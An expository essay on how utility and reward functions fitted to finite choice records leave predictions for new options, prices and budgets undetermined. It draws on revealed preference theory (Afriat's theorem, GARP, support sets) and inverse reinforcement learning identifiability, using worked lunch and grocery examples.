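# Why a utility function fitted to past choices leaves choices in new situations undetermined

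## Fitting a utility function to choices, and using it to predict

A utility function gives each option a number, so that a chooser takes the option with the highest number. Economists have long used such functions to describe what people buy. Since about 2000, researchers in artificial intelligence have used a similar function, the reward function, to describe what a person or machine is trying to achieve. It scores each step in a longer course of behaviour. Nobody can observe either function directly, so an analyst collects a record of choices, searches for a function that matches it, and uses that function to predict what the same chooser will do next.

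Predicting new choices is less reliable than fitting past ones, because many utility functions can match the same record perfectly and still give different predictions for a choice outside it. Some of these differences never arise, because the analyst only wants to predict choices like those already recorded. Others determine whether a tax forecast is accurate or whether a self-driving car can handle an unfamiliar road.

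### Four lunches and a new dish

Suppose a woman eats at the same canteen every day, and a colleague writes down the dishes on offer and the one she chose.

| Day | Dishes available | Dish taken |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | soup, salad, sandwich | soup |
| Tuesday | salad, sandwich | salad |
| Wednesday | soup, curry | curry |
| Thursday | curry, salad | curry |

This is choice data, a finite record of which option someone took from which set of available options. One utility function that fits it gives curry 4, soup 3, salad 2 and sandwich 1. On each day, the dish she took has the highest number among the dishes available. A function that does this for every entry rationalises the record. Ties count as a fit, so a function that gives every dish the same number rationalises this record and every other record too. The problem with new options also arises among functions with no ties.

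The four entries happen to determine a complete ranking of the four dishes. Curry and the sandwich never appeared on the same day, but she chose curry over soup and soup over the sandwich, so every function that fits must rank curry at least as high as the sandwich. Even on a new menu with only those two dishes, the fitted functions therefore predict that she will choose curry, unless the two are tied.

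On Friday the canteen adds dumplings. Here are two ways of extending the function:

| | Curry | Soup | Salad | Sandwich | Dumplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function u | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Function v | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both u and v fit all four lunches. For Friday's choice between curry and dumplings, u predicts that she will take the dumplings, and v predicts the curry. Friday's menu is therefore a distinguishing case, meaning a choice on which two functions that fit the existing data give different predictions.

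The same thing happens with any record, however long. Let the recorded menus be B₁, …, Bₙ and the options chosen from them c₁, …, cₙ. A function u rationalises the record when, for every i, u(cᵢ) ≥ u(x) for every option x in Bᵢ. Now take an option z that appears in none of the menus. We can set u(z) to any number k without changing u elsewhere, and every inequality still holds because each compares two options from a recorded menu. If k is higher than all the other values of u, the function predicts that z will be chosen from every menu that includes it, whereas if k is lower than all of them, it predicts that z will be chosen only when it is the only option.

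The colleague has seen her take curry twice, so he might guess that she likes hot, filling food and will choose the dumplings. He may well be right, but he is assuming that warmth and bulk add to the appeal of every dish in the same way, which her choices from the four menus do not show. This is a structural assumption, a restriction on the form of utility, beliefs or decision-making that the data alone do not establish.

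Replacing a single best function with a probability distribution over many doesn't solve the problem either. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) start with a prior distribution over the chooser's possible preferences and use the observed behaviour to update it to a posterior. This reports what the analyst knows more honestly, but in the dumpling example the four lunches are equally probable whatever the value of k. If the analyst's prior treats k as independent of the other numbers, the posterior for k is the same as the prior. If the prior links dumplings to curry, the lunches do shift the estimate of k, but only through the link that the analyst supplied.

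The woman may have a firm opinion of dumplings, even though the analyst can't infer it from her past choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices, while the revealed preference theory popular among economists equates preferences with choice behaviour or dispositions to choose. The proof holds on either view.

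### Rescaling, and differences that change a choice

Different utility functions can also represent the same ranking. Multiplying every number in u by ten doesn't change which option has the highest number on any menu. As long as the options are sure things, any other change that preserves the order of the numbers also leaves the predicted choices the same. The numbers therefore give only a ranking of the dishes, not how much better one is than another. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the chooser's preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A).

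When the options include gambles, fewer changes to the utility numbers leave the predicted choices the same. Suppose the canteen starts selling a mystery box that contains curry half the time and a sandwich the other half, and she values a gamble at its expected utility, the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. With curry at 4 and the sandwich at 1, the box is worth 2.5, so she would choose soup, which is at 3. Raising curry from 4 to 10 keeps the four dishes in the same order and still fits every recorded choice, but the box is now worth 5.5, so she would choose it over soup.

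For someone who maximises expected utility, only one kind of change leaves every choice among gambles alone: multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant and adding another constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with three holidays. A traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4. The two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1, and they agree about every lottery over the three cities. (They would not be interchangeable for someone adding up the welfare of several travellers, but that is a different use of the numbers from predicting what one traveller does.)

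So when a change in the numbers still fits the recorded choices, whether it is harmless depends on which choices the analyst wants to predict. Stretching the value of curry doesn't affect predictions while the canteen sells only plain dishes, but it can change them once the canteen sells mystery boxes. Moving dumplings from 5 to 0 fits the recorded choices just as well but reverses the prediction for Friday.

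Many theorems in decision theory establish that a utility function is unique apart from rescaling, given the chooser's complete ranking of all the options, including gambles. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) points out that decision theorists often treat this uniqueness as a guarantee that choice data will reveal the utility function, and argues that it is not enough when the set of choices is finite. An experiment covers only some of the pairs of options that a complete ranking covers.

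Economists call a utility function identified when the data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely, apart from harmless rescaling. It is partially identified when they narrow it down but leave more than one possibility. A prediction can also be identified, even when the function behind it is not. In the lunch example, u and v both fit the record, so the function is only partially identified, but the record does identify the choice between curry and a sandwich if we set ties aside. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields' methods, reports similar results for much richer models, in which some predictions about changed conditions are the same for all the preferences that fit the data. A forecaster therefore needs to check whether all the utility functions that fit the data give the same prediction for the choice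 in question.

In machine learning, a situation is in-distribution when it comes from the same range and mix of situations as the data used for fitting or training, and out-of-distribution when it doesn't, as with a new option, a new price or a changed environment. The usual way to check a fitted model is to hold back part of the data and see how well the model predicts it. That check cannot tell u from v in the lunch example, because both predict the right choice on every menu without dumplings.

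### Why economists and AI researchers ask the same question

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past sales don't show what a much lower tax would do. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what the market would look like under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These conclusions depend on how people would choose at prices the data barely cover.

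A summary of past behaviour can forecast a policy's effect only if the policy has varied enough in the past. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)* gives the example of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions. To assess its impact, an analyst has to know what investors want from trading, not just how they trade now. A utility function gives an answer for the untried case, but, as the dumplings example shows, it does so whether or not the data support that answer.

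AI researchers came to the question from engineering. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It works well where the reward is easy to write down, as in chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Nobody knows how to write down the reward for driving considerately. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the behaviour of people who already do the task. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. It improved route quality by 16–24%.

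Engineers hope that the inferred reward will also guide the agent in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Rawat and Rust describe how this can fail. A car whose reward was inferred from city driving may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside, where traffic behaves differently, if the fitted reward mixes what drivers want with how city traffic moves. The Danish example has the same problem, but there the new situation is a new tax rate.

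Economists who study sequences of decisions use models of dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard version of these is the same model as a standard version of inverse reinforcement learning. The economist explains irregular behaviour by supposing that each option's payoff includes a random shock, which the chooser sees and the analyst does not. The AI researcher supposes that the chooser receives a bonus for varying her actions. When the shocks and the bonus are scaled to match, both models make the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value including its later consequences, so nobody can tell the two explanations apart from a record of situations and actions, however long. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models (2025)* observes that both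 fields also rely on structural assumptions to infer rewards from behaviour.

They differ more in why they want the answer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an engineer who only wants to imitate a demonstrator can accept a reward that misstates the demonstrator's aims, provided it helps the imitation, but someone trying to learn what a person really wants cannot. The engineer can use the wrong reward only as long as it produces the right behaviour, and the example of the city car suggests that this may not be long.

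Inverse reinforcement learning is the younger field. Its precursor in engineering is R. E. Kalman's 1964 paper on when a given control system counts as optimal. Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Ng and Russell gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also identified a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, just as the utility function that ranks every dish equally fits any choice of lunch. Ng and Russell therefore picked the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This produces a single answer, but the preference for sharp separation comes from the analyst rather than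 the observations.

Economists had started some sixty years earlier. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers through what they buy, on the principle that someone who takes one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) cautions that this grew into a broad programme containing several distinct theories. The strand that matters for fitting utility functions concerns consistency. Samuelson's condition rules out direct reversals, such as taking soup over salad one day and salad over soup another. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer cycles, in which a consumer reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) notes that both men assumed the analyst could observe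 the consumer's entire demand function, meaning her purchases at every combination of prices and income, so no price would be new to the analyst. Sydney Afriat dropped this assumption in 1967 and asked what can be learned from a finite list of purchases, which is all the data an analyst has in practice.

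## What a finite record of choices fixes and what it leaves open

Afriat's data are a list of shopping trips. For each trip, the analyst knows the prices and the quantities bought, and assumes the buyer could have chosen any other bundle (combination of goods) that cost no more than she spent. Each purchase therefore shows her choosing one bundle over infinitely many others, which makes this kind of record much more informative than the four canteen lunches.

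Two shopping trips are enough to work through the theory. Suppose a buyer shops for apples and beans, both sold loose by the kilo, where (4, 1) means 4 kilos of apples and 1 kilo of beans.

| Trip | Price of apples | Price of beans | Bundle taken | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1 | £2 | (4, 1) | £6 |
| Second | £2 | £1 | (1, 4) | £6 |

The analyst wants to know what she will buy when both goods cost £1 a kilo and she has £5 to spend.

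### Afriat's theorem

Let pₜ be the list of prices on trip t, xₜ the bundle she took, and p·x the cost of bundle x at prices p. She directly reveals a preference for xₜ over x if pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ, because she could have afforded x and took xₜ instead. If x cost strictly less, the preference is strict, since she could have bought x and had money left for something better. This step assumes local nonsatiation, which means close to any bundle there is another she would like more. Without that assumption, a function giving every bundle the same number would fit any record, as it did in the canteen.

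Revealed preferences can form chains. If she reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂ and for x₂ over x₃, she indirectly reveals one for x₁ over x₃. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions in these chains. If a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ must not have cost strictly less than xₛ on trip s.

The two trips satisfy GARP. The second bundle would have cost £9 on the first trip, and the first bundle would have cost £9 on the second, so she never chose one when she could have afforded the other. A buyer who spent all her money on the more expensive good each time would violate GARP. She would buy (0, 3) on the first trip and (3, 0) on the second, and each bundle would have cost only £3 on the trip when she bought the other.

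Afriat's theorem, as Adams (2013), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, sets it out, is that the following four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function rationalises the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each trip, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.
4. Some continuous, monotone and concave utility function rationalises the purchases.

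A continuous utility function has no jumps, and a monotone one never falls when the buyer gets more. With a concave function, a bundle halfway between two others has at least the average of their utilities, so each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before.

The inequalities in the third statement are called the Afriat inequalities. Uₜ stands for the utility of the bundle from trip t, and λₜ for the utility of an extra pound on that trip. Under each inequality, the utility of another bundle can exceed Uₜ by at most λₜ for every extra pound that bundle would have cost on trip t. In the example, each bundle would have cost £3 more than she spent on the other trip, so the two inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ + 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 3λ₂.

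Any solution gives a utility function that fits. For each trip, take the expression Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ), and let u(x) be the smallest of these values:

u(x) = minₜ [Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)]

At the bundle xₜ, the expression for trip t equals Uₜ, and the inequalities ensure that no other trip's expression is lower, so u(xₜ) = Uₜ. For any other bundle x she could have afforded on trip t, pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, so its utility is at most Uₜ and her purchase was a best choice. The function is continuous, monotone and concave because it is the minimum of straight-line functions that rise with every good.

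The step from GARP to the numbers is easiest to show when no two purchases are revealed preferred to each other. We sort the purchases so that each comes before every purchase it is revealed preferred to, and give the first one any utility and a λ of 1. For each later purchase, we pick a utility low enough to satisfy the caps from the earlier ones, then a λ large enough that its own cap on each earlier bundle is above that bundle's utility. A large enough λ always exists, because every earlier bundle cost strictly more on the later trip than the bundle she took then. In practice, a computer finds the numbers by linear programming.

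Here are three solutions for apples and beans, all with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and with a and b for the kilos of each good:

| | U₁ | U₂ | Utility function | Choice at prices (1, 1) with £5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 6 | 6 | min(a + 2b, 2a + b) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| g | 6 | 9 | min(a + 2b, 2a + b + 3) | (1, 4) |
| h | 9 | 6 | min(a + 2b + 3, 2a + b) | (4, 1) |

All three functions fit both purchases. For example, on the second trip, 2a + b was at most 6 for every bundle she could afford, so g could not exceed 9, and (1, 4) reaches 9. On the new budget, the three functions predict three different choices. There are many more solutions because λ need not be 1, and some functions of other forms also fit.

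### Properties that purchases cannot refute

The first and fourth statements together imply that no finite record of this kind can show that continuity, monotonicity or concavity fails. Suppose the buyer's real utility function has jumps, or falls after the tenth kilo of apples, or isn't concave. As long as it is locally nonsatiated and explains her purchases, another function with none of these features explains them too.

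Concavity is the least obvious of the three. A buyer who dislikes mixtures might have a utility function equal to the larger of g and h, which also fits both trips. On the new budget she would choose (1, 4) or (4, 1), each with a utility of 9, over the even split, which has a utility of 7.5. Her utility function is not concave, but if the analyst later sees her take (1, 4), he can explain all three purchases with g, which is concave.

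More trips could show the analyst that she dislikes mixtures only if her choices violated GARP, in which case no utility function would fit them. He would have to see her pass over (2.5, 2.5) for (1, 4) on one day and for (4, 1) on another. Suppose she takes (1, 4) when the even split costs less. The even split lies halfway between the other two bundles, so its cost is the average of theirs, and (4, 1) must be cheaper still. She has therefore passed over (4, 1) too. By the same reasoning, if she takes (4, 1) on a day when the even split costs less, she has also passed over (1, 4), and the two trips together violate GARP.

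This argument depends on a fixed price per kilo. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, study the closely related property of convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. With fixed prices, convexity adds nothing testable to GARP, and they credit Reny (2015) with extending this result to infinitely many observations. Convexity becomes testable under some other price schedules. If a shop charges steeply for apples beyond the third kilo, a buyer may afford both (1, 4) and (2.5, 2.5) but not (4, 1), so she can turn down the even split without also turning down (4, 1). A simple bulk discount on one good bends the budget the other way, so that the bundles outside it form a convex set. Quah and Tang prove that whenever those bundles form a convex set, convexity again adds nothing testable to GARP.

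An analyst working with ordinary prices can assume that the utility function is concave without risking contradiction by the purchase data. For the same reason, the assumption does not narrow the analyst's predictions for a new budget.

### What she might buy on a new budget

The three functions gave 1, 2.5 and 4 kilos of apples on the £5 budget. To find every possible answer, suppose she buys *a* kilos of apples and 5 − *a* of beans. At the prices of the first trip, this bundle would have cost *a* + 2(5 − *a*) = 10 − *a* pounds. If *a* is greater than 4, that is less than the £6 she spent, so she strictly revealed a preference for (4, 1) over the new bundle. But (4, 1) costs exactly £5 at the new prices, so buying the new bundle would reveal a preference for it over (4, 1), which violates GARP. The same reasoning with the second trip rules out less than 1 kilo of apples.

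She might buy any amount of apples from 1 to 4 kilos. The functions min(a + 2b, 2a + b + k) fit both trips for any k from −3 to 3, and they predict (5 − k)/2 kilos of apples, which gives every amount in that range. Her £5 budget alone would allow anything from 0 to 5 kilos, so the two recorded purchases rule out two fifths of the possibilities. Hal Varian introduced this set in 1982, and economists call it the support set. It contains every choice from the new budget that is consistent with the recorded choices and with utility maximisation.

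If she now has £20 to spend at the same prices, the record is consistent with any way of spending it. Each possible bundle would have cost at least £20 at the prices of either earlier trip, when she had only £6, so she has never turned any of them down. The functions f, g and h predict 10, 8.5 and 11.5 kilos of apples, and an analyst who had tried only these might conclude that she will buy about ten. But the predictions are close because the functions share a shape, which the record does not establish. The function min(a + 2b, 2a + b, 9 + 0.5a + 0.4b) also fits both purchases, and it predicts that she will buy 20 kilos of apples and no beans. Swapping the 0.5 and the 0.4 gives 20 kilos of beans and no apples. Adams states the general rule that if the new budget does not cross any of the old ones, the support set is the whole of the new budget.

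Predictions for several new budgets must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a second new budget gives her £12.50, with apples at £2 a kilo and beans at £3. Her past choices leave every choice on this budget open when it is considered alone, but the even split uses up both this budget and the £5 one exactly, which links them. If she would buy 3 kilos of apples on the £5 budget, she can't buy only 2 on the second, where apples are relatively cheaper, because on each budget she would then be turning down the other bundle even though it cost less than the one she chose. An analyst who picks a possible answer for each budget separately can therefore end up with predictions that no single utility function produces.

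Adams forecast real shoppers' choices using the Kantar Worldpanel, which follows individual consumers' purchases. She started from ordinary statistical forecasts and moved them the smallest distance needed to make them consistent with utility maximisation. For three intersecting new budgets, she had to adjust the forecasts for 1.8% of individuals when she checked each budget separately, and for 10.4% when she required the forecasts to be consistent with one another. The adjustment gives a single prediction from inside the support set, but which one depends on the initial statistical forecast.

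With more than two goods, the support set tends to fill the budget. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure how much GARP excludes by calculating what fraction of the ways a buyer could divide her money on a given set of budgets satisfy it. For the two trips with apples and beans, the fraction is 8/9, because she violates GARP only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on the more expensive good both times. Someone dividing her money at random would do that one time in nine.

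For a fixed number of trips, Crawford and Tian prove that this fraction approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within limits and keep varying across goods. A violation requires a cycle of revealed preferences, and every cycle includes a bundle that the buyer could have afforded on another trip even though prices on that trip were higher on average, relative to what she spent. She could have afforded it only if it was weighted heavily towards goods that were comparatively cheap on that other trip. With many goods, nearly all ways of dividing a budget spread the money too evenly for this to happen.

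The effect is large even for modest shopping lists. In simulations with prices modelled on the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households, nine goods were enough for more than 90% of all possible behaviour over ten trips to satisfy GARP. With 24 goods, the figure was 99.96%. Even with 50 trips, it reached 95% by 20 goods.

To turn these figures into predictions, we can treat nine of the ten trips as the record and the tenth as the new budget. If 99.96% of all ways to spend on the ten budgets satisfy GARP, then nine consistent purchases leave, on average, at least 99.96% of the tenth budget open. The average is over buyers who divide their money at random, which real shoppers don't do. Even so, an analyst probably couldn't forecast a full basket of groceries from GARP and ten trips alone.

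### Which bundles the record can rank

The analyst may also want to know which of two bundles the buyer would prefer, even if no budget ever offers her that choice. Varian's 1982 paper defines two sets for any given bundle. The "revealed preferred" set contains the bundles that every continuous, monotone and concave utility function fitting her past choices ranks higher, and the "revealed worse" set contains those that every such function ranks lower.

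The bundle from the first trip, (4, 1), is revealed preferred to every bundle that would have cost less than £6 that day. The only bundles revealed preferred to it are those with at least as much of both goods and more of one. Many bundles are in neither set, including (2.5, 2.5), which would have cost £7.50, and (1, 4), which would have cost £9.

Varian proved that for any bundle in this gap, some well-behaved functions that fit the record rank it above the reference bundle and others rank it below. For example, the function f assigns a utility of 7.5 to the even split and 6 to (4, 1), whereas h assigns them 7.5 and 9. Further analysis of the same purchases therefore cannot settle the ranking, even if the analyst assumes that the utility function is well-behaved.

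Utility functions that fit the same purchases can give different estimates of the cost of living. Suppose economists want to know how much the buyer would need at the second trip's prices to be as well off as she was with (4, 1). The functions f, g and h all fit her purchases perfectly, but under g she would need £3, because g assigns 3 kilos of beans the same utility as (4, 1). Under f she would need £6, and under h she would need £9, the full cost of buying (4, 1) again.

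*The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to countries. It bounds what a reference consumer would have to spend at one country's prices to match a standard of living from another. The cost of the original bundle at those prices is always an upper bound, and a cheaper bundle revealed to be at least as good can lower it. Small linear programs compute the bounds, which tighten with more data.

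Past choices determine the answers to some welfare questions more closely. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2024) compares lists of prices instead of bundles. In its example, a shopper buys 5 units of petrol and 4 of food at prices of 3 and 1, spending 19. At prices of 2 and 2 she could have bought the same basket for 18, so she would have been better off with those prices. The method assumes that she weighs what she buys against what she spends, and that these comparisons never form a cycle. The paper uses Canadian and British household surveys to estimate what share of households had gained or lost from changes in prices, and its bounds are almost always less than ten percentage points wide. The changes had already happened, so the surveys covered both sets of prices in each comparison.

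### Using people with different incomes to narrow the bounds

The choices made from the two £6 budgets didn't narrow down the choice from the £20 budget, because the £20 budget lay entirely outside them. Household surveys often have this problem. As people's spending rises from year to year, their budgets move outwards and seldom cross, so the purchases of one year exclude little in the next. In *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008), Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford got around this by estimating how purchases change with total spending at each year's prices, a relationship economists call an Engel curve or expansion path. They could estimate it because each year of a survey covers households with many different incomes, all facing roughly the same prices.

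In the example of apples and beans, suppose other shoppers' purchases show that, at each trip's prices, people with more money buy the two goods in the same proportions. Someone with £24 would then buy (16, 4) at the first trip's prices and (4, 16) at the second's. Both bundles cost exactly £20 at the new prices, so the earlier argument applies again, and the support set shrinks from between 0 and 20 kilos of apples to between 4 and 16. For each old list of prices, the tightest limit comes from the level of spending at which the bundle bought would use up exactly the new budget at the new prices. A bundle bought with less money gives a weaker limit, and one bought with more money exceeds the new budget, so it can't be compared.

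Equal proportions made the arithmetic easy, but the method doesn't need them. Blundell, Browning and Crawford estimated the shape of the paths from the British Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, with a different set of relative prices for each year. Their bounds were tight when the new prices fell within the range already observed, and wide when they fell outside it.

The apple example shows why. The new prices of £1 each lie between the two old price lists, one with cheap apples and one with dear apples, so the first trip gives an upper limit on apples and the second a lower one. If the buyer had also taken (3, 2) with apples at £5 and beans at £6, and (2, 3) with those prices reversed, the interval would shrink from 1–4 kilos to 2–3. Now suppose apples go up to £3 while beans stay at £1, and she has £7, just enough for (1, 4). Apples are relatively dearer than on either trip. She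 won't buy more than 1 kilo, because she has already revealed a preference for (1, 4) over the bundles with more apples. But she might buy none, because the analyst has never seen her choose at prices like these or more extreme ones, so the record gives no lower limit above zero.

Using Engel curves assumes that richer households show what poorer ones would do with more money. Adams left them out of her forecasts because she wanted to let tastes differ freely between individuals. *Partial identification with entropy regularized optimal transport* (2026) studies the problem with 1,320 households from the 1995/96 wave of the same British survey. It bounds how a household's shares of spending on food and leisure respond when its total spending rises, using the household head's income to separate the effect of spending from differences in taste. A second version adds the assumption that no household's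 food share rises with its total spending.

The method also works only if tastes stay the same. A purchase from 1975 is evidence about choices in 1999 only if the same preferences produced both. When Blundell, Browning and Crawford tested this, they found departures from the revealed preference conditions and measured how much tastes would have had to shift to account for them. Adding earlier years widens the range of observed prices, which tight bounds require, but it also allows more time for tastes to change.

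Adams found that stable tastes could not explain the trends in British tobacco consumption since 1980. But she also proved that if the taste for just one good may vary over time, utility maximisation can explain any set of purchases that meets a weak condition on variability. An analyst who allows such variation freely can therefore predict almost nothing, so Adams looked for the smallest change in taste that would fit the data.

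### Populations, and people who contradict themselves

Most surveys do not follow the same people from year to year, so the analyst sees how a population divided its purchases at each list of prices but cannot link one person's choices across years. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, derive the tightest possible bounds on demand at new budgets from such data. They assume that everyone maximises some utility function and place no restriction on how tastes differ. In outline, the analyst considers every mixture of utility-maximising buyers that would reproduce the observed shares, and finds the largest and smallest values these mixtures allow for the quantity being predicted.

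Suppose everyone in a town made the same two purchases of apples and beans. On the £5 budget, the town's average could be anywhere from 1 to 4 kilos of apples. Even if the average were 2.5 kilos, everyone might follow f and take the even split, or half might follow g and half h, with nobody taking the even split.

Deb and colleagues explain that applying this to surveys takes extra steps because the underlying test needs large samples of people who face the same prices and spend the same total. No real survey provides such samples, so researchers first have to estimate what people would have bought at a common level of spending. *Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values of Conditional Linear Programs* (2026) improves a later step with a statistical method that uses households' background characteristics to estimate the bounds and their margins of error.

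All of these bounds require the buyers to satisfy GARP, and many don't. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 portfolio choices among three goods at widely varying prices. Only 20 satisfied GARP over all 50 choices. For the other 134, the support set is empty, because adding a new choice can't remove a contradiction already in the record.

Economists often use the critical cost efficiency index to measure how far a buyer's choices fall short of consistency. They shrink every budget by multiplying it by the same factor, and the index is the largest factor that removes the contradictions. The shopper who bought only the more expensive good scores 0.5, because on each day the bundle she bought on the other day would have cost half of what she spent. The average in the experiment was 0.87. Aguiar and Kashaev warn that the index is sensitive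 to how researchers design the measurement, citing a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues.

Instead of using the index, they took Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose model for predicting time series, and trained it further on 40,000 simulated shoppers whose purchases satisfied GARP. They then gave it each real participant's first 35 choices and asked it to predict later ones. Its error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next choice and 17–18% lower over the next 5, 10 or 15. So training on consistent choices improves predictions even for people who are only roughly consistent, at least for further choices from the same experiment.

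The forecaster also gives a single best guess where GARP gives a set. Part of that extra precision comes from how the researchers simulated their shoppers. For each purchase, their program divided the budget at random, with every division equally likely, and kept the result if it caused no violation. For the buyer of apples and beans, the same procedure would spread her next purchase evenly between 1 and 4 kilos of apples, for an average of 2.5. f also predicts 2.5, but the simulated average would come from the rule for drawing purchases, since her two trips fit 1 kilo or 4 kilos just as well as 2.5.

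## Whether more choices of the same kind close the gap

Two more shopping trips narrowed the buyer's possible choices on the £5 budget from 1–4 kilos of apples to 2–3. If the analyst watches her shop at more prices, the range may shrink towards a single amount. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this happens, and their theorems give grounds for confidence as long as the record covers every kind of choice the analyst wants to predict.

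In 1978, Andreu Mas-Colell found conditions under which observing more of a consumer's purchases closes the gap in the limit. As Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis explain in *Exact inference from finite market data* (2022), he considered a growing list of purchases whose prices come arbitrarily close to every possible price. At each stage the analyst picks a preference that fits the purchases so far. Under Mas-Colell's conditions, whichever preferences the analyst picks converge to the one that generated the purchases. The main condition limits how sharply purchases can change with income. Some such condition is necessary because two different preferences can lead to the same purchases at every price.

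Kübler and colleagues add that if the buyer's preferences are smooth and she strictly prefers one bundle to another, a finite number of purchases will eventually reveal that preference, provided both bundles lie in the region that her purchases gradually fill. The analyst can't say in advance how many purchases this will take, and after any fixed number there are some pairs of bundles that he can't yet rank.

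### Choosing between two options at a time

Many experiments offer people pairs of options instead of budgets. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) studies an experimenter, Alice, who asks a subject, Bob, to choose from one pair after another. Suppose each pair is two glasses of lemonade that differ only in sugar, which can range from 0 to 100 grams per litre. After each choice, Alice picks any preference that fits all of Bob's choices so far.

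Her fitted preferences converge to Bob's if they eventually agree with every strict preference he has. If he strictly prefers 60 grams to 20, then from some point on her fitted preferences must rank every amount close enough to 60 above every amount close enough to 20.

This requires Bob's preferences to be continuous, meaning that a strict preference between two amounts also holds for amounts very close to them. If he could love 40 grams and hate 40.1, Alice could learn nothing from his choices about amounts she hadn't tried.

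Continuity still allows complete indifference, which fits any record, so Alice could pick it at every stage and never learn anything. Chambers and colleagues rule this out by requiring local strictness, a more general form of the local nonsatiation in Afriat's theorem. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Complete indifference violates this condition, as does a preference that treats all amounts between 40 and 60 grams as equally good.

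Even if each fitted preference is locally strict, the sequence of fitted preferences can converge to the wrong one. Suppose Bob always prefers the sweeter glass and Alice never offers him lemonade with no sugar at all. A utility function could equal 1 at zero grams, fall to 0 at some tiny amount of sugar, and climb to 1 again at 100 grams. If the tiny amount is smaller than any she has offered, the function fits every choice, yet it ranks sugar-free lemonade level with the sweetest. When she tries smaller amounts, she can keep fitting his choices by moving the dip closer to zero, without ever correcting the ranking of sugar-free lemonade.

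Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever Bob's preference is and whatever pairs Alice offers, there are locally strict preferences that fit all his choices at every stage yet converge to complete indifference. One way to build them is to give the amounts she has offered their correct utilities and let the utility function swing far up and down in the gaps between them. As the gaps shrink, every amount has both very good and very bad amounts right next to it.

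To prevent this, Alice has to restrict the preferences she considers to a closed class, meaning one that contains the limit of any converging sequence of preferences in it. For lemonade, she might assume that Bob has an ideal amount of sugar and always takes the glass closer to it. For bundles of goods, she might assume that more of everything is better and that Bob's preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

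With that restriction, any fitted preferences she picks from the class will converge to Bob's, provided that:

1. Bob's own preference belongs to the class, and every preference in the class is complete, continuous and locally strict.
2. The options she uses are dense in the set of options, so that every option in the set has some of them arbitrarily close to it.
3. She eventually offers every pair that she can form from the options she uses.

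There is also a technical condition on the set of options, which ordinary bundles and lotteries satisfy.

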